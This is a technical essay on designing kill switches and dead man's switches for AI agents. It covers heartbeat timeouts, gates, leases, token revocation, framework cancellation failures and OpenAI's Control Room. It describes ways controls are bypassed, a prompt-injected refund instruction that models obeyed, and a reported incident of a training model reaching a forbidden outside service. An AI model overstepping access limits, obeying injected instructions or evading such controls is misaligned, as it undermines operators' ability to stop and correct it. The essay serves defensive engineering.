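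A fixed timeout is better for the gate that protects the shop's money. According to Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, a slow or unreliable network increases the mean and variance of the intervals between heartbeats, so the detector waits longer before it suspects a failure. This is sensible for Hazelcast, whose software stores data across several computers, but it would raise the shop's limit on unsupervised refunds when the network is slow or unreliable. An attacker could also delay heartbeats a little more each hour until the detector accepts a long gap between them. With a fixed timeout, the operator can state the limit in advance and test it.

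The probabilities are also less exact than they look. In theory, a φ threshold of 8 means one mistake in 100 million, but in the week-long test, thresholds had to rise to between 8 and 12 before single lost heartbeats stopped causing false suspicions. The bell curve describes small variations in delay fairly well, but not lost heartbeats.

Phi (φ) is more useful where a late decision only causes delay, such as when a watchdog decides whether to replace a silent agent. A system can use both methods, with a rising φ alerting the operator early and a fixed timeout closing the gate. Hazelcast uses a fixed deadline by default, according to its *Failure Detector Configuration*, whose example sends heartbeats every 5 seconds and has a timeout of 120 seconds.

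### The full time budget of a stop

The timeout covers only part of the time between a fault and the last action that takes effect. Someone or something has to detect the fault, decide to stop, and deliver that decision to the gate. After the gate closes, permissions it gave out earlier may still work, and actions it has already allowed may still be under way. In the worst case, the total time is the sum of these five delays.

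The table gives invented but plausible figures for the shop. In one column the monitor fails, and in the other it detects fraud and prompts a person to confirm the stop. In this version, the gate issues the agent one-minute payment passes instead of approving each refund separately.

| Part of the stop | The monitor dies | The monitor spots fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 25 s, the timeout | 10 s, the time between checks |
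| Decision | 1 s, because the gate looks at its clock once a second | 120 s for a person to answer |
| Delivery | None, because the timer is in the gate | 25 s if the order gets lost |
| Cached permissions | 60 s | 60 s |
| Actions already under way | 5 s | 5 s |
| Worst case | 91 s | 220 s |

The 25-second limit on delivery holds only if the monitor also withholds its heartbeats, so that the gate closes at the timeout even if the order never arrives. Without that fallback, a lost order could leave the gate open indefinitely.

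The timeout isn't the largest entry in either column. Cutting it from 25 seconds to 15 would save 10 of the 91 seconds and probably cause many more false stops. Having the gate approve every refund itself would save 60 seconds. When the monitor detects fraud, the person's response takes the longest, so the shop could let the monitor close the gate first and then ask the person whether to reopen it. Cached permissions need a fixed expiry time in any case, and a lease provides one as long as the clocks that enforce it are reliable.

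A published stopping time means little without its starting point. OpenAI's 35-second figure for Control Room, for example, counts from the halt order, so it excludes the time needed to detect the problem and decide to halt.

The owner can also calculate the timeout from the loss the shop can bear. If the agent can issue one refund every two seconds, and the gate allows up to $100 each, a compromised agent can cost the shop up to $50 a second. An owner who can accept a loss of $2,000 therefore has 40 seconds between the last moment the monitor's checks cover and the last refund allowed. If permissions aren't cached, the timeout can be 35 seconds, which leaves five seconds for the age of the data behind the last heartbeat. Limiting the agent to one refund every ten seconds would reduce the loss over the same 40 seconds to $400.

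### Settings in use

Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running programs across many machines, calls each machine a node. According to Kubernetes' *Node Status*, a node sends a heartbeat by renewing a small record every 10 seconds. After 50 seconds without a heartbeat, the control software marks the node's condition as unknown. It then stops assigning new programs to the node by default and may evict those already there. If a renewal fails, the node tries again after 200 milliseconds, then at growing intervals of up to 7 seconds. If the gate confirms each heartbeat, a monitor can retry the same way, which covers brief faults without adding any exposure.

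The 50-second default is the result of experience. *KEP-589*, an older Kubernetes design proposal, gives the default as 40 seconds, with another limit of five minutes before evictions began. Red Hat's *Update KCM node-monitor-grace-period* records that the default was due to change in version 1.32. Red Hat's *Further increase the default node-monitor-grace-period* reports that even 50 seconds proved too short for components to reconnect and finish their requests in OpenShift, the company's commercial version of Kubernetes, so Red Hat raised the default there to 55. One sentence on the current Kubernetes page still gives 40 seconds, so an operator should check the value on the running system.

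The Kubernetes reference page *kube-controller-manager* (version 1.36) says the heartbeat timeout should be a multiple of the node's reporting interval, to leave room for retries. It should also exceed the sum of two network timeouts that determine how long a program takes to notice a dead connection. A gate's timeout should allow for this delay too, because a monitor whose connection has silently failed can't reconnect until it notices the failure.

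The control software uses shorter times. When several copies run for reliability, only one leads. By default, the leader tries to renew its position every 2 seconds and gives up if it hasn't succeeded within 10 seconds. The other copies wait 15 seconds before trying to take over, so that the old leader stops before a new one starts.

Trading exchanges offer timers that are closer to a dead man's switch for agents. An automated trader may have hundreds of open orders, and if its program loses its connection, those orders stay on the market while prices move. The trader can ask the exchange to cancel all its orders if the program stops calling. Kraken's *Dead man's switch*, which covers futures, recommends a call every 15 to 20 seconds with a 60-second timeout, so that a brief network failure doesn't cancel the orders. For its spot market, Kraken recommends a call every 15 to 30 seconds with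 the same timeout. A 30-second interval is risky because after one lost call, the next is due just as the timer expires.

BitMEX's *Cancel All Of Your Order(s) After a Specified Timeout* suggests a call every 15 seconds and a timeout of 60 seconds. Binance's *Auto-Cancel All Open Orders (TRADE)* suggests a call every 30 seconds and a timeout of 120 seconds, and advises traders to leave a margin because the exchange checks the countdowns about every 10 milliseconds. Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction* recommends a heartbeat interval of 5 seconds, the shortest it supports, but only if the trader's connection is fast and reliable enough.

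| System | Heartbeat interval | Timeout | Timeout in intervals | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status protocol of Gosmar and colleagues, worked example | 10 s | 25 s | 2.5 | The server marks the agent unreachable |
| Kubernetes nodes | 10 s | 50 s | 5 | No new programs, and possible eviction |
| Kraken futures | 15 to 20 s | 60 s | 3 to 4 | Cancels all orders |
| Kraken spot | 15 to 30 s | 60 s | 2 to 4 | Cancels all orders and switches the timer off |
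| BitMEX | 15 s | 60 s | 4 | Cancels all orders |
| Binance futures | 30 s | 120 s | 4 | Cancels all orders for one contract |

Most of these systems allow for more lost heartbeats than the 2.5-interval rule does. But their timeouts suit their own risks, and an agent that acts every two seconds could take 60 actions within Binance's 120-second timeout.

The exchanges' timers also differ from a gate in what they do when they expire. When Kraken's spot timer expires, the exchange cancels the open orders and disables the timer until the trader's next call. If only the part of the trading program that makes those calls has crashed, the rest can keep placing orders that no timer will cancel. The trader can also switch the timer off by sending a timeout of zero. For an AI agent, the operator would have to let the monitor do this but not the agent. Binance's *Set Auto-Cancel All Open Orders (Kill-Switch)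 Config (TRADE)* describes a stricter version for its options market, in which the exchange cancels the open orders when the countdown ends and then rejects every new one until a heartbeat arrives or the trader turns the feature off.

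## Putting the check where every action must pass

A gate that closes on time stops only the actions that go through it. Suppose a developer at the refund shop wrote a test script that calls the payment company directly, and left it on the agent's machine with a working key. If the monitor fails, the gate closes 25 seconds later, but an agent that finds the script can still use it to pay refunds.

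The shop's design lacks complete mediation, which requires every action with an effect to pass the check every time. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes this as a design principle for secure systems. Whether a stop mechanism can meet it depends mostly on where the check is placed.

### Six places to deny an action

| Where the check sits | What still works if the agent's code is faulty | What gets past it |
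|---|---|---|
| An instruction to the model | Nothing reliable | Anything the model does anyway |
| The agent's own code | Nothing reliable | Any action that skips or outruns the check |
| A tool gateway in a separate process | Denial of every call that reaches the gateway | Tools with another route or key |
| Credentials | Refusal by the receiving service after expiry, or once it learns of a revocation | Credentials that are still valid, and work the service has already accepted |
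| The network | Blocking of every forbidden connection | Misuse of permitted connections, and changes to local files |
| The model server | Refusal of further model output | Scripts already running, queued actions and other models |

An instruction such as "issue no refunds until further notice" works only if the model complies. A check in the agent's own code doesn't depend on the model's compliance, but it runs in the same process as the malfunctioning agent. *Agenra* (2026), a language for rules about which tool calls an agent may make, enforces the boundary between agent and monitor inside a single Python process. *Agenra* acknowledges that this does not isolate arbitrary Python code, so an agent that can run its own code might alter or bypass the monitor.

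A gateway in a separate process survives such faults. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes one called ARM, which is the only route from the model's software to the tools. The agent can't edit the gateway's rules, and a denial from any of ARM's four layers of checks is final.

As *Kairos* (2026) points out, a monitor at the gateway can observe only the actions that an agent declares. If the declared action is "run this program", the program may open a connection that doesn't pass through the gateway. *Kairos* therefore puts its monitor on the host computer's input and output. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system, and decides whether to allow each one before the operating system carries it out. It can block one harmful operation inside a tool call and let the rest continue. It also caches each decision for the rest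 of the agent's run, so a stop mechanism built on it would have to override the cache.

A network rule can prevent the agent's machine from connecting to anything except the gate, but it can't distinguish a $40 refund from a $4,000 one. The two work well together because the network rule forces every request to the gate, and the gate checks whether to allow it.

OpenAI's Control Room acts at the model server, which can cut off an agent's next decision even if the surrounding code is faulty. This does not stop a refund script that the agent has already started, because the script needs no further decisions.

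I expect most shops to want several of these at once. The refund shop's gate should run as a separate process, hold the only payment key and send the refunds itself. A network rule should block other routes. Cutting off the model is then a useful second way to stop the agent.

### Stop functions in six agent frameworks

Many developers rely on their agent framework, the software library that runs the loop of model outputs and tool calls, to stop an agent. Frameworks offer cancellation, timeouts and pauses for human approval. In *Stop Means Stop* (July 2026), Sajjad Khan tested whether these functions stop agents in six open-source frameworks.

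Khan first wrote down what an operator would reasonably expect, in four clauses:

1. Between a pause for approval and the decision, none of the run's gated actions takes effect.
2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. After a resume, each action takes effect at most once.
4. Once the caller has seen a cancellation or timeout, no further action of the run takes effect.

No framework formally specifies this guarantee. Khan infers it from function names, documentation and practitioners' advice. An action "takes effect" once the tool can no longer take it back by itself, such as when the tool hands over an email for delivery.

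The basic tests used no AI model, so a model's unpredictability could not explain the results. Each test ran a small workflow of ordinary functions in which an "action" added a line to a log. Khan decided in advance what would count as a violation, so the log showed whether one had occurred.

| Framework and version | Acts during an approval pause | Repeats an action on resume | Acts after cancellation | Acts after timeout |
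|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes, on a worker thread | The caller waits past the deadline and the action lands |
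| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first failure defeats the purpose of asking for approval. Suppose the refund agent's model requests two things in one step, a $400 refund that a manager must approve and a replacement kettle for the same customer. The framework holds the refund but orders the kettle while the manager is still reading. If the manager then rejects the whole claim as false, the kettle is already on its way. All five frameworks that ask for approval before an action did this. (CrewAI asks for human feedback only after the tool has run, so it had no barrier to test.)

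The manager can't prevent this by answering faster, because LangGraph finishes the current step before it returns control to anyone who could answer. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the pause took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval.

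When a paused step resumes, both versions of LangGraph run it again from the beginning, repeating any action it took before the pause. If the step pays a refund and then asks for approval to close the case, the customer gets the refund twice. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's keep completed work.

Cancellation fails when a tool runs on a worker thread, because the framework can't interrupt the thread. The framework reports the run as cancelled, but the thread still finishes its work, such as making a payment. Asynchronous Python tools stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them, but in LangGraph.js even asynchronous tools kept running after cancellation.

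Timeouts can fail in the same way, though the frameworks differ most here. OpenAI's framework does not attach its own timeout to a tool it couldn't interrupt, which seems right to me. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no timeout for a whole run, so Khan tested them with a deadline set by the surrounding program.

Moving to a sturdier workflow engine helps only partly. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, which keeps a journal of completed steps. The journal prevented the repeated action, but the other three failures remained. A Temporal task can detect its cancellation only by sending heartbeats. A task that sent them stopped, but one that sent none completed its action after the cancellation.

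#### How often live models trigger the failure

A parallel action can leak past an approval pause only if the model requests both in the same step. To see this happen end to end, Khan ran four models on LangGraph with three tasks chosen because they tended to produce such requests. Without an external gate, the action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs:

| Model | Leaks in 300 runs | Leaks in 300 runs with the gate |
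|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 |

The action leaked whenever a model made the parallel request, so DeepSeek had zero leaks because it requested its actions one at a time, not because LangGraph blocked any.

The 18% average doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. On ten tasks that Khan wrote, GPT-4o requested a gated action and a harmless lookup in the same batch in 14% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. On a public customer-service benchmark, the models produced 71 batches containing a gated action, and none of these also contained a harmless lookup. But GPT-4o put two or more consequential actions together in nine of its 52 batches. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks with two independent consequential steps, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all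 500 runs. Newer models may well behave differently, but the frameworks' part of the failure doesn't depend on the model.

A check that every action must pass also doesn't depend on the model's good intentions. Khan put an instruction to issue a refund into a support ticket and ran four models on it 100 times each. In 121 of the 400 runs, the model requested the refund alongside its lookups, and all 121 refunds went out while the run was paused for approval.

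### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a small separate program that has to release each action before the tool performs it. The tool's software submits the action with the name of the run, a key that identifies the action (such as "refund" plus the order number) and a flag for whether a person must approve it. SoundGate then checks, in this order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
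2. If it has already released this action in this run, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a decision comes.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

The frameworks still start actions at the wrong times, but the gate now holds or refuses them. In Khan's tests, this blocked every violation in all six frameworks. The key must stay the same when a framework repeats a step. Otherwise, SoundGate will treat the repeat as a new action and release it.

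Each tool needs a wrapper that submits the action to the gate and performs it only after a release. The wrapper is 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript. It blocks the action if it can't reach the gate. Khan checked this by never starting the gate in one test and killing it partway through another. He also sent the gate 180,000 malformed messages, including forged approvals and half-finished lines, and none produced a release.

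A wrapper protects only the tools that a developer remembers to wrap. Khan wrote a program that searches code for unwrapped calls, but it misses calls that the code assembles while running. Rules in the operating system are stronger. One arrangement puts the tool in an isolated network from which it can reach only the gate, and another has the operating system refuse connections to any address except the gate's. Under either, a forgotten tool fails with an error the first time it tries to act, so the developer learns of the omission before it does harm. Neither covers effects that travel through shared files or memory, which need their own filters.

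#### Why a crashed watchdog releases nothing

SoundGate has no timer that can release a held action. Only a decision can move an action out of the held state, and each decision must carry a code computed from a secret that the approver holds. The watchdog, a separate program, also has the secret and uses it to reject overdue actions. If the watchdog crashes, overdue actions stay held until the approver approves or rejects them.

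When the watchdog is working, its rejection is final. In a test with a half-second limit, a rejected action stayed rejected even if it was resubmitted or a valid approval arrived late.

A crash is harmless here only because the gate is already holding the action. If a separate watchdog had to close an open gate, a watchdog crash would leave the gate open. The gate should therefore enforce the heartbeat timeout itself by checking the heartbeat's age before each action.

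#### Verification, cost and limits

Khan proved that a mathematical model of the gate's decision logic obeys its safety rules. One proof covers any number of runs and actions. An exhaustive search of a small case, with four runs and three keys, covered about 75 million states and found no violation. To check that the program matched the model, Khan ran the same 12 million random operations through both and found no difference in their outputs. This is a strong test of the program, but not a proof that it obeys the safety rules.

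Random testing found a bug in an early version where resubmitting a held action with the approval flag switched off released the action, and a later decision could then release it again. Model checking found another bug, in which a late rejection marked an action as rejected after the gate had already released it.

In 20 customer-service conversations, each lasting over half a minute, the gate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write and let all 20 legitimate writes through. If the gate has to save each decision to disk before answering, the typical delay is about 7 to 11 milliseconds. Both delays are trivial compared with the time a model takes to reply.

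Several limits matter to a builder:

- **Honest wrappers.** The wrapper sets the approval flag, so a compromised wrapper can declare that a refund needs no approval. The refund shop's gate should decide this from its own rules.
- **Honest approvers.** The gate can check that a decision came from someone with the secret, but not that the person was careful or acting freely.
- **Actions in several stages.** Some payments have an authorization and a later capture. Each needs its own release, and rejecting the capture doesn't undo the authorization.
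- **Finished actions.** The gate can't recall an action it has released.
- **Operating system.** Khan built and tested the stronger network rules only on Linux.

### Leases and the clocks they depend on

Asking a gate about every action is the safest arrangement, but it takes a round trip and makes every action wait if the gate is down. A lease lets its holder act without asking until a set time. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the idea for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. It works like this:

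1. A workstation fetches a file, and the server grants it a lease of 10 seconds. During that time the server won't let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval.
2. Five seconds later, the workstation reads the file again. It uses its own copy without asking.
3. After the 10 seconds, it has to check with the server before using the copy again.
4. If someone wants to change the file, the server asks every leaseholder for approval. If it can't reach one of them, it waits for that lease to end and then makes the change.

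The last step makes leases useful for stopping things, because the server is then entitled to act as though the workstation had stopped, even without hearing from it. Similarly, if the shop gives a payment program one-minute leases and then loses contact with it, the program's right to pay ends within a minute.

Whether the program has really stopped by then depends on the clocks. Gray and Cheriton subtract two things from the term that the server grants:

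usable term = granted term − time for the lease to arrive − allowance for clock error

If the shop grants 60 seconds, delivery takes 0.2 seconds and the allowance is 1 second, the payment program may rely on the lease for 58.8 seconds. (If the result is negative, it may not rely on it at all.)

Clock errors are dangerous when the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, because the server may then treat the lease as over while the holder is still using it. The opposite errors only make the holder stop early and ask again.

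The two clocks don't need to show the same time of day. According to Gray and Cheriton, it is enough that their drift has a known limit, because the server can then send the lease as a duration. The holder doesn't know exactly when the server started counting, so it should count from when it sent its request, which is always earlier. It should also stop slightly before the end:

holder's limit ≈ granted term × (1 − 2 × largest drift)

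The factor of two allows for one clock running fast while the other runs slow. If neither clock gains or loses more than 0.02%, the margin is 24 milliseconds on a 60-second lease and about 35 seconds on a 24-hour lease. Drift is therefore a minor problem for short leases on healthy machines, and pauses are a much bigger one.

### A process that wakes up after its lease has ended

Suppose the payment program's lease ends at 2:05:00. At 2:04:59 the program checks its clock, finds a second left and prepares to send a refund. The computer then suspends the program for two minutes. At 2:06:59 the program resumes at the next instruction, which sends the refund almost two minutes after the lease ended. It doesn't check the clock again first because it receives no signal that it was suspended.

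In *How to do distributed locking*, Kleppmann (2016) explains that another check just before sending doesn't help, because the program can pause between the check and the sending. Such pauses have many causes, including garbage collection, which halts a program while its language runtime reclaims unused memory. These halts have sometimes lasted minutes, and the database HBase once had this bug. Network delays can cause the same problem even if the program never pauses. In one incident at GitHub, the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds, long enough for a request sent under a valid lease to arrive after the lease had ended.

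The receiving system has to solve this problem because the holder can't. Kleppmann's solution is a fencing token, a number that rises each time a program gets the lease. Suppose one program gets the lease with number 33 and pauses. The lease ends, and a second program gets it with number 34 and sends a write carrying that number. When the first program wakes and sends its write with number 33, the storage system rejects it because it has already received 34. Hazelcast's documentation describes a lock that works this way, and the etcd project, which makes a store for shared settings and locks, provides a small two-program demonstration.

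Kleppmann's concern was two programs competing for one lease, but after a stop there may be no second program to send number 34 to the receiving system. The highest number that system has received would then still be 33, and it would accept the late refund. To prevent this, the operator has to tell the receiving system directly that 34 is now the lowest acceptable number.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, tested this difference with actions that an agent had scheduled before the stop. The receiving system accepted the late action in both runs where the controller only cancelled the task, and in a run where the issuer had retired the agent's authority but the receiving system hadn't received the update. Once the receiving system refused the old number, it rejected the action, including after a restart and when an outdated process sent it. The tests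 covered only a handful of scripted cases and didn't measure real services, but the logic doesn't depend on the sample size.

The same paper explains that signs of a stop other than the end of a process establish little. An acknowledged cancellation shows only that some component accepted the request. The issuer no longer accepts a revoked token, but the agent may have already used it to obtain another.

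A fencing number guards against late programs but not against a compromised agent, which could write 34, or 1,000, on its request. The issuer should therefore put the number inside a signed token that the agent can't alter.

The shop can't close one last gap alone. The payment company doesn't check the shop's numbers, so the gate has to act as the receiving system. But the gate is also a program, and it can pause after its check and before it sends the refund. If the payment company lets a request carry an expiry time, the gate should set one. If the company offers no expiry, no fence and no way to look up what happened to a request, the shop can't be sure that everything has stopped. Zhu and Wang's protocol reports such a case as "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't change that to a success.

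### Short-lived access tokens

An access token is a signed credential that lets its holder use a service, usually until a stated time. It is a lease that the receiving service checks against its own clock, so the service refuses the program that wakes at 2:06:59 with a token that expired at 2:05:00. Some services allow a grace period for clock differences, which the operator should add to the token's life when calculating exposure.

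The drawback is that the service often doesn't check with the issuer whether the token is still valid. Okta, which manages logins and permissions, describes this problem in *Understanding the Okta for AI Agents Kill Switch*. An administrator has to manually disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues the agent's tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing ones keep working until they expire, unless the administrator also revokes them.

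Suppose the refund agent has a one-hour token for the payment company, and the operator disables the agent one minute after the token is issued. At one refund every two seconds, the agent can still pay 1,770 refunds before the token expires. With a one-minute token, it could pay at most 30.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) sets the length of a lease according to the risk. In its example, an agent may hold read permission for up to 60 minutes but write permission for only 20. Credentials expire no later than their lease, and the issuer enforces this without the agent's cooperation. I would use a much shorter lease for refunds. The issuer should also renew a token only while the monitor's heartbeat is recent, or the agent will keep receiving tokens after the monitor has stopped.

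#### Why revocation doesn't replace expiry

Revoking a token early is worth doing, but the revocation has to reach every place that might accept the token. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides this process into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, queues a message and gets an acknowledgement. The receiving server then stores the message, each tool gateway starts enforcing the revocation, and finally forbidden actions no longer take effect. An operator's screen may well show success after the third or fourth stage.

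Their main experiment had eight gateways, each with a cached copy of the agent's permission. Two servers received revocations, and each passed them to four of the gateways. The researchers cut only the link between one server and its gateways. That server still acknowledged and stored every revocation, yet 112 of 225 forbidden calls took effect in each of the 30 rounds. These were exactly the calls sent to the four cut-off gateways, so the failure rate of about 50% results from the experiment's design and shouldn't be expected elsewhere.

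The team then let an agent choose each next call itself. When the revocation reached the gateways, the gateways denied all 31 later calls. When it reached only the receiving server, the gateways allowed 344 calls, and the agent made 145 changes to files and databases.

An unreachable gateway cannot receive a message revoking an agent's permission. The permission cached there must therefore expire automatically, soon enough that the operator can accept any loss that occurs before then.

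An action may no longer be allowed even if its token is valid. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of two purchasing agents that each have permission to buy one item, when the user wanted only one in total. The system has to check the remaining quantity and reserve it in one indivisible step, so that the agents can't both claim the last item. The refund shop needs the same for its nightly limit on refunds, and the count has to be in the gate because refunds from every copy of the agent pass through there.

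### A gate in pseudocode

This gate checks each refund and sends it itself. The word `require` raises an error unless the condition is true.

```
on refund request (message):
    try:
        request = parse(message)
        token   = check_signature(request.token)
        rule    = rules[request.tool]
        require rule.permits(request)
        log.write(request, give_up_after = 2 s)

        require stop_order == NONE
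        require token.number == current_number
        require clock() < token_end[token.id]
        require 0 <= clock() - challenge_time <= 25 s
    on any error:
        refuse(message)
        return

    send_to_payment_company(request)
```

`challenge_time` is when the gate sent the challenge that the monitor's latest valid heartbeat answered. `token_end` lists when each token expires, by the gate's own clock.

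Each kind of bad input leads to the same refusal:

| Input | Example | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No heartbeat has arrived since the gate started | `challenge_time` has no value, so the last check fails |
| Stale | The monitor died 40 seconds ago | The age is over 25 seconds |
| Malformed | The message breaks off halfway | `parse` raises an error |
| Unknown | The agent requests a tool that has no rule | The lookup in `rules` raises an error |

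The conditions define when to allow an action, and the gate denies everything else. If the gate has never received a heartbeat, the time of the last heartbeat is missing. In JavaScript, subtracting a missing value gives "not a number", and any greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. The rule "if the age is over 25 seconds, deny" would therefore let the refund through, while "allow only if the age is at most 25 seconds" would block it.

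The gate runs the checks that depend on time after it saves the record, because saving can take up to two seconds, during which the heartbeat may go stale or a stop order may arrive. The saved record therefore shows only that the action was requested, and the gate should add the outcome later.

Sending the refund comes after the error handling so that a connection that breaks during sending isn't reported as a refusal. The payment company may already have paid, and an agent told that the refund was refused could try again and pay the customer twice. Restarts can also cause double payments. The gate should record the outcome as unknown and ask the payment company whether it paid.

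When the gate blocks an action, it should notify the agent, as *Kairos* recommends for held actions. Otherwise the agent may carry on as though the refund had gone through and tell the customer that the money is coming.

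## How OpenAI's Control Room stops research jobs

The refund shop can protect itself by guarding one payment key. A research laboratory has no single tool to guard, because its agents write and run code and use many different tools, but every agent needs output from a model. On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built a stop mechanism that relies on this need. *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every research job that uses a model, from agents in training to bulk data processing, and can cut off a job's access to model output.

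### From registration to refusal

Suppose a researcher wants to test how well a new model fixes software bugs. The test runs 1,000 copies of an agent at once, and a second model grades their work. In the process that Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* sets out, the job would go through these steps:

1. The researcher links the job to an approved safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence about the job's risks. OpenAI requires one for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.
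2. When the job starts, its code requests an identifier from Control Room.
3. Each time the job needs output, its code sends the identifier to a model server, a machine that runs one of the models. The server checks with Control Room before it replies.
4. If something goes wrong, a person or a monitoring system sends Control Room an order to terminate that identifier.
5. Control Room records the job as terminated. From then on, every model server refuses the job's requests, whichever model they are for.

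The safety case is the least settled part. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published six weeks earlier, describes such cases as a goal the company is still working towards. In it, OpenAI concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. Approval therefore offers less assurance than it would for an aircraft.

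Terminating the bug-fixing test's identifier cuts off all 1,000 agents and the grader without interrupting other jobs. A job can use several models on different servers, and one server can handle several jobs, so switching off a server would interrupt other researchers' work and miss the parts of the test that run elsewhere.

But anyone who copies the design has to protect the identifiers. A terminated job could keep running if its code sent another job's identifier, or if software that restarts failed jobs registered it again under a new one. Tying each identifier to a credential that only one job holds would prevent the first problem. To prevent the second, the new system's equivalent of Control Room would need to refuse a terminated job a new identifier until a person approves the request.

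### Why the check sits in the model server

OpenAI does not require every research job to check for a stop order itself. Researchers and their teams write the code for these jobs and change it often, and no central group controls it. OpenAI considers such code unsuitable for a critical protection, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). A team might forget the check or break it while fixing something else.

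Far fewer pieces of software produce model output, and OpenAI deploys them more centrally and uniformly. A check in that software works even if the experiment's own code is full of errors. It is also close to the complete mediation that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, because every request for output has to pass it.

The model server handles requests for output but can't monitor their consequences. It can refuse to generate the bug-fixing agent's next decision, but it can't allow the agent to read a file while forbidding it to delete one. An operator who needs that distinction still has to put a gate in front of the tools.

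### What happens when Control Room fails

If Control Room stops working, the model servers refuse all requests until it recovers. The rule applies whether a software error brings the service down, someone switches it off, or an attacker tampers with it. At the time of the announcement, the rule already covered all research jobs on OpenAI's most capable models, and Diario TI reports that the company expected to extend it to the rest within days.

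One faulty service can therefore halt all of this research at once, whereas Google chose to fail open when one of its own central checks fails. OpenAI's choice fits the work because, although a delay wastes money and time, researchers can usually run the experiment again.

The rule makes Control Room a dead man's switch as well as a kill switch, because a job needs repeated permission to continue. Like any fail-closed rule, it doesn't help if the service keeps running but gives wrong answers, for instance because an attacker has made it approve every job.

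A working Control Room also doesn't prove that a job is being monitored. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI runs every such job on its most capable models with a monitor, a second model that reviews everything the first one does. If the monitor crashes while Control Room stays up, nothing in the published rule would make Control Room refuse the job. OpenAI may have a separate safeguard for this case. If it doesn't, the remedy is the same as at the refund shop, with the central service denying output to any job whose monitor has stopped sending heartbeats.

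### Where the 35 seconds come from

A stop order can take up to 35 seconds to work because OpenAI has to cache permissions to handle the volume of requests, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*.

OpenAI hasn't broken the figure down, but an invented example shows how such a delay can arise. Suppose each model server stores a permission for 30 seconds. One server gets permission for the bug-fixing test at 10:00:00, and Control Room receives the termination order at 10:00:01. The server keeps replying to the test until its stored permission expires at 10:00:30. If the order had arrived at 10:00:29, the server would have cut the test off one second later.

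The average delay on one server would be about 15 seconds, but a large job would usually take longer to stop completely. If the test uses 50 servers that renew their permissions at different times, at least one has probably renewed just before the order and will keep running for almost the full 30 seconds.

If each of the 1,000 agents acts every two seconds and keeps getting output for 35 seconds after the order, together they take 17,500 more actions. The same cache would probably delay the fail-closed stop too, because a server with a valid stored permission doesn't have to contact Control Room and so doesn't detect that it is down.

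#### What it would take to remove the cache

OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero. Checking with Control Room on every request would do this, but it would greatly increase Control Room's load. Suppose there are 1,000 model servers, each serving 20 jobs, and each job sends 10 requests a second to each of its servers. With permissions that last 30 seconds, Control Room handles about 670 checks a second. If the servers checked every request, it would handle 200,000 a second, and every request would have to wait for an answer.

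Without a cache, Control Room would also have to be far more reliable, because under the fail-closed rule no research job would get any output during even a three-second fault. With a cache, the same fault affects only the servers whose permissions expire during it. OpenAI would need several copies of the service, with matching records of which jobs are terminated. Otherwise, a job refused by one copy could get permission from another.

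A less demanding improvement is to keep the cache and also send each termination order straight to the model servers. Most jobs would then stop almost at once. The stored permissions must still expire, though, because an order can't reach a server behind a broken link, as Liu and colleagues found with revocations. The maximum delay would therefore stay the same.

Jobs can also receive output after a stop order if the server checks for the order only before starting each reply, since a reply may take two minutes to write. To prevent any output after the order, the server must cut off replies in progress.

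### Searching for servers without the check

The termination order and the fail-closed rule both depend on code in the model server. A server without this code never contacts Control Room, so it keeps producing output after a termination order and during an outage. An engineer might accidentally start such a server from an old copy of the software, or someone might disable the code on purpose.

OpenAI therefore uses ordinary programs and AI agents to continually search its research infrastructure for model servers that run without Control Room or with the connection to it disabled. This is the same problem as the forgotten payment script at the refund shop, on a much larger scale. CIOL points out that OpenAI has published no independent assessment showing that it has closed off every way of bypassing Control Room.

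A search finds an unchecked server only after it has started. A stronger safeguard would be to keep unchecked servers from getting a model to run. For example, the storage system could release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, only to servers that prove they are running the approved software. Searches would still be useful for finding copies of the weights already made.

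### The September delay

In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached an outside service it should not have had access to. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes (about 12, according to CIOL), and a person acknowledged it about three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff were unsure whether the monitoring system was supposed to stop the run, and they stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

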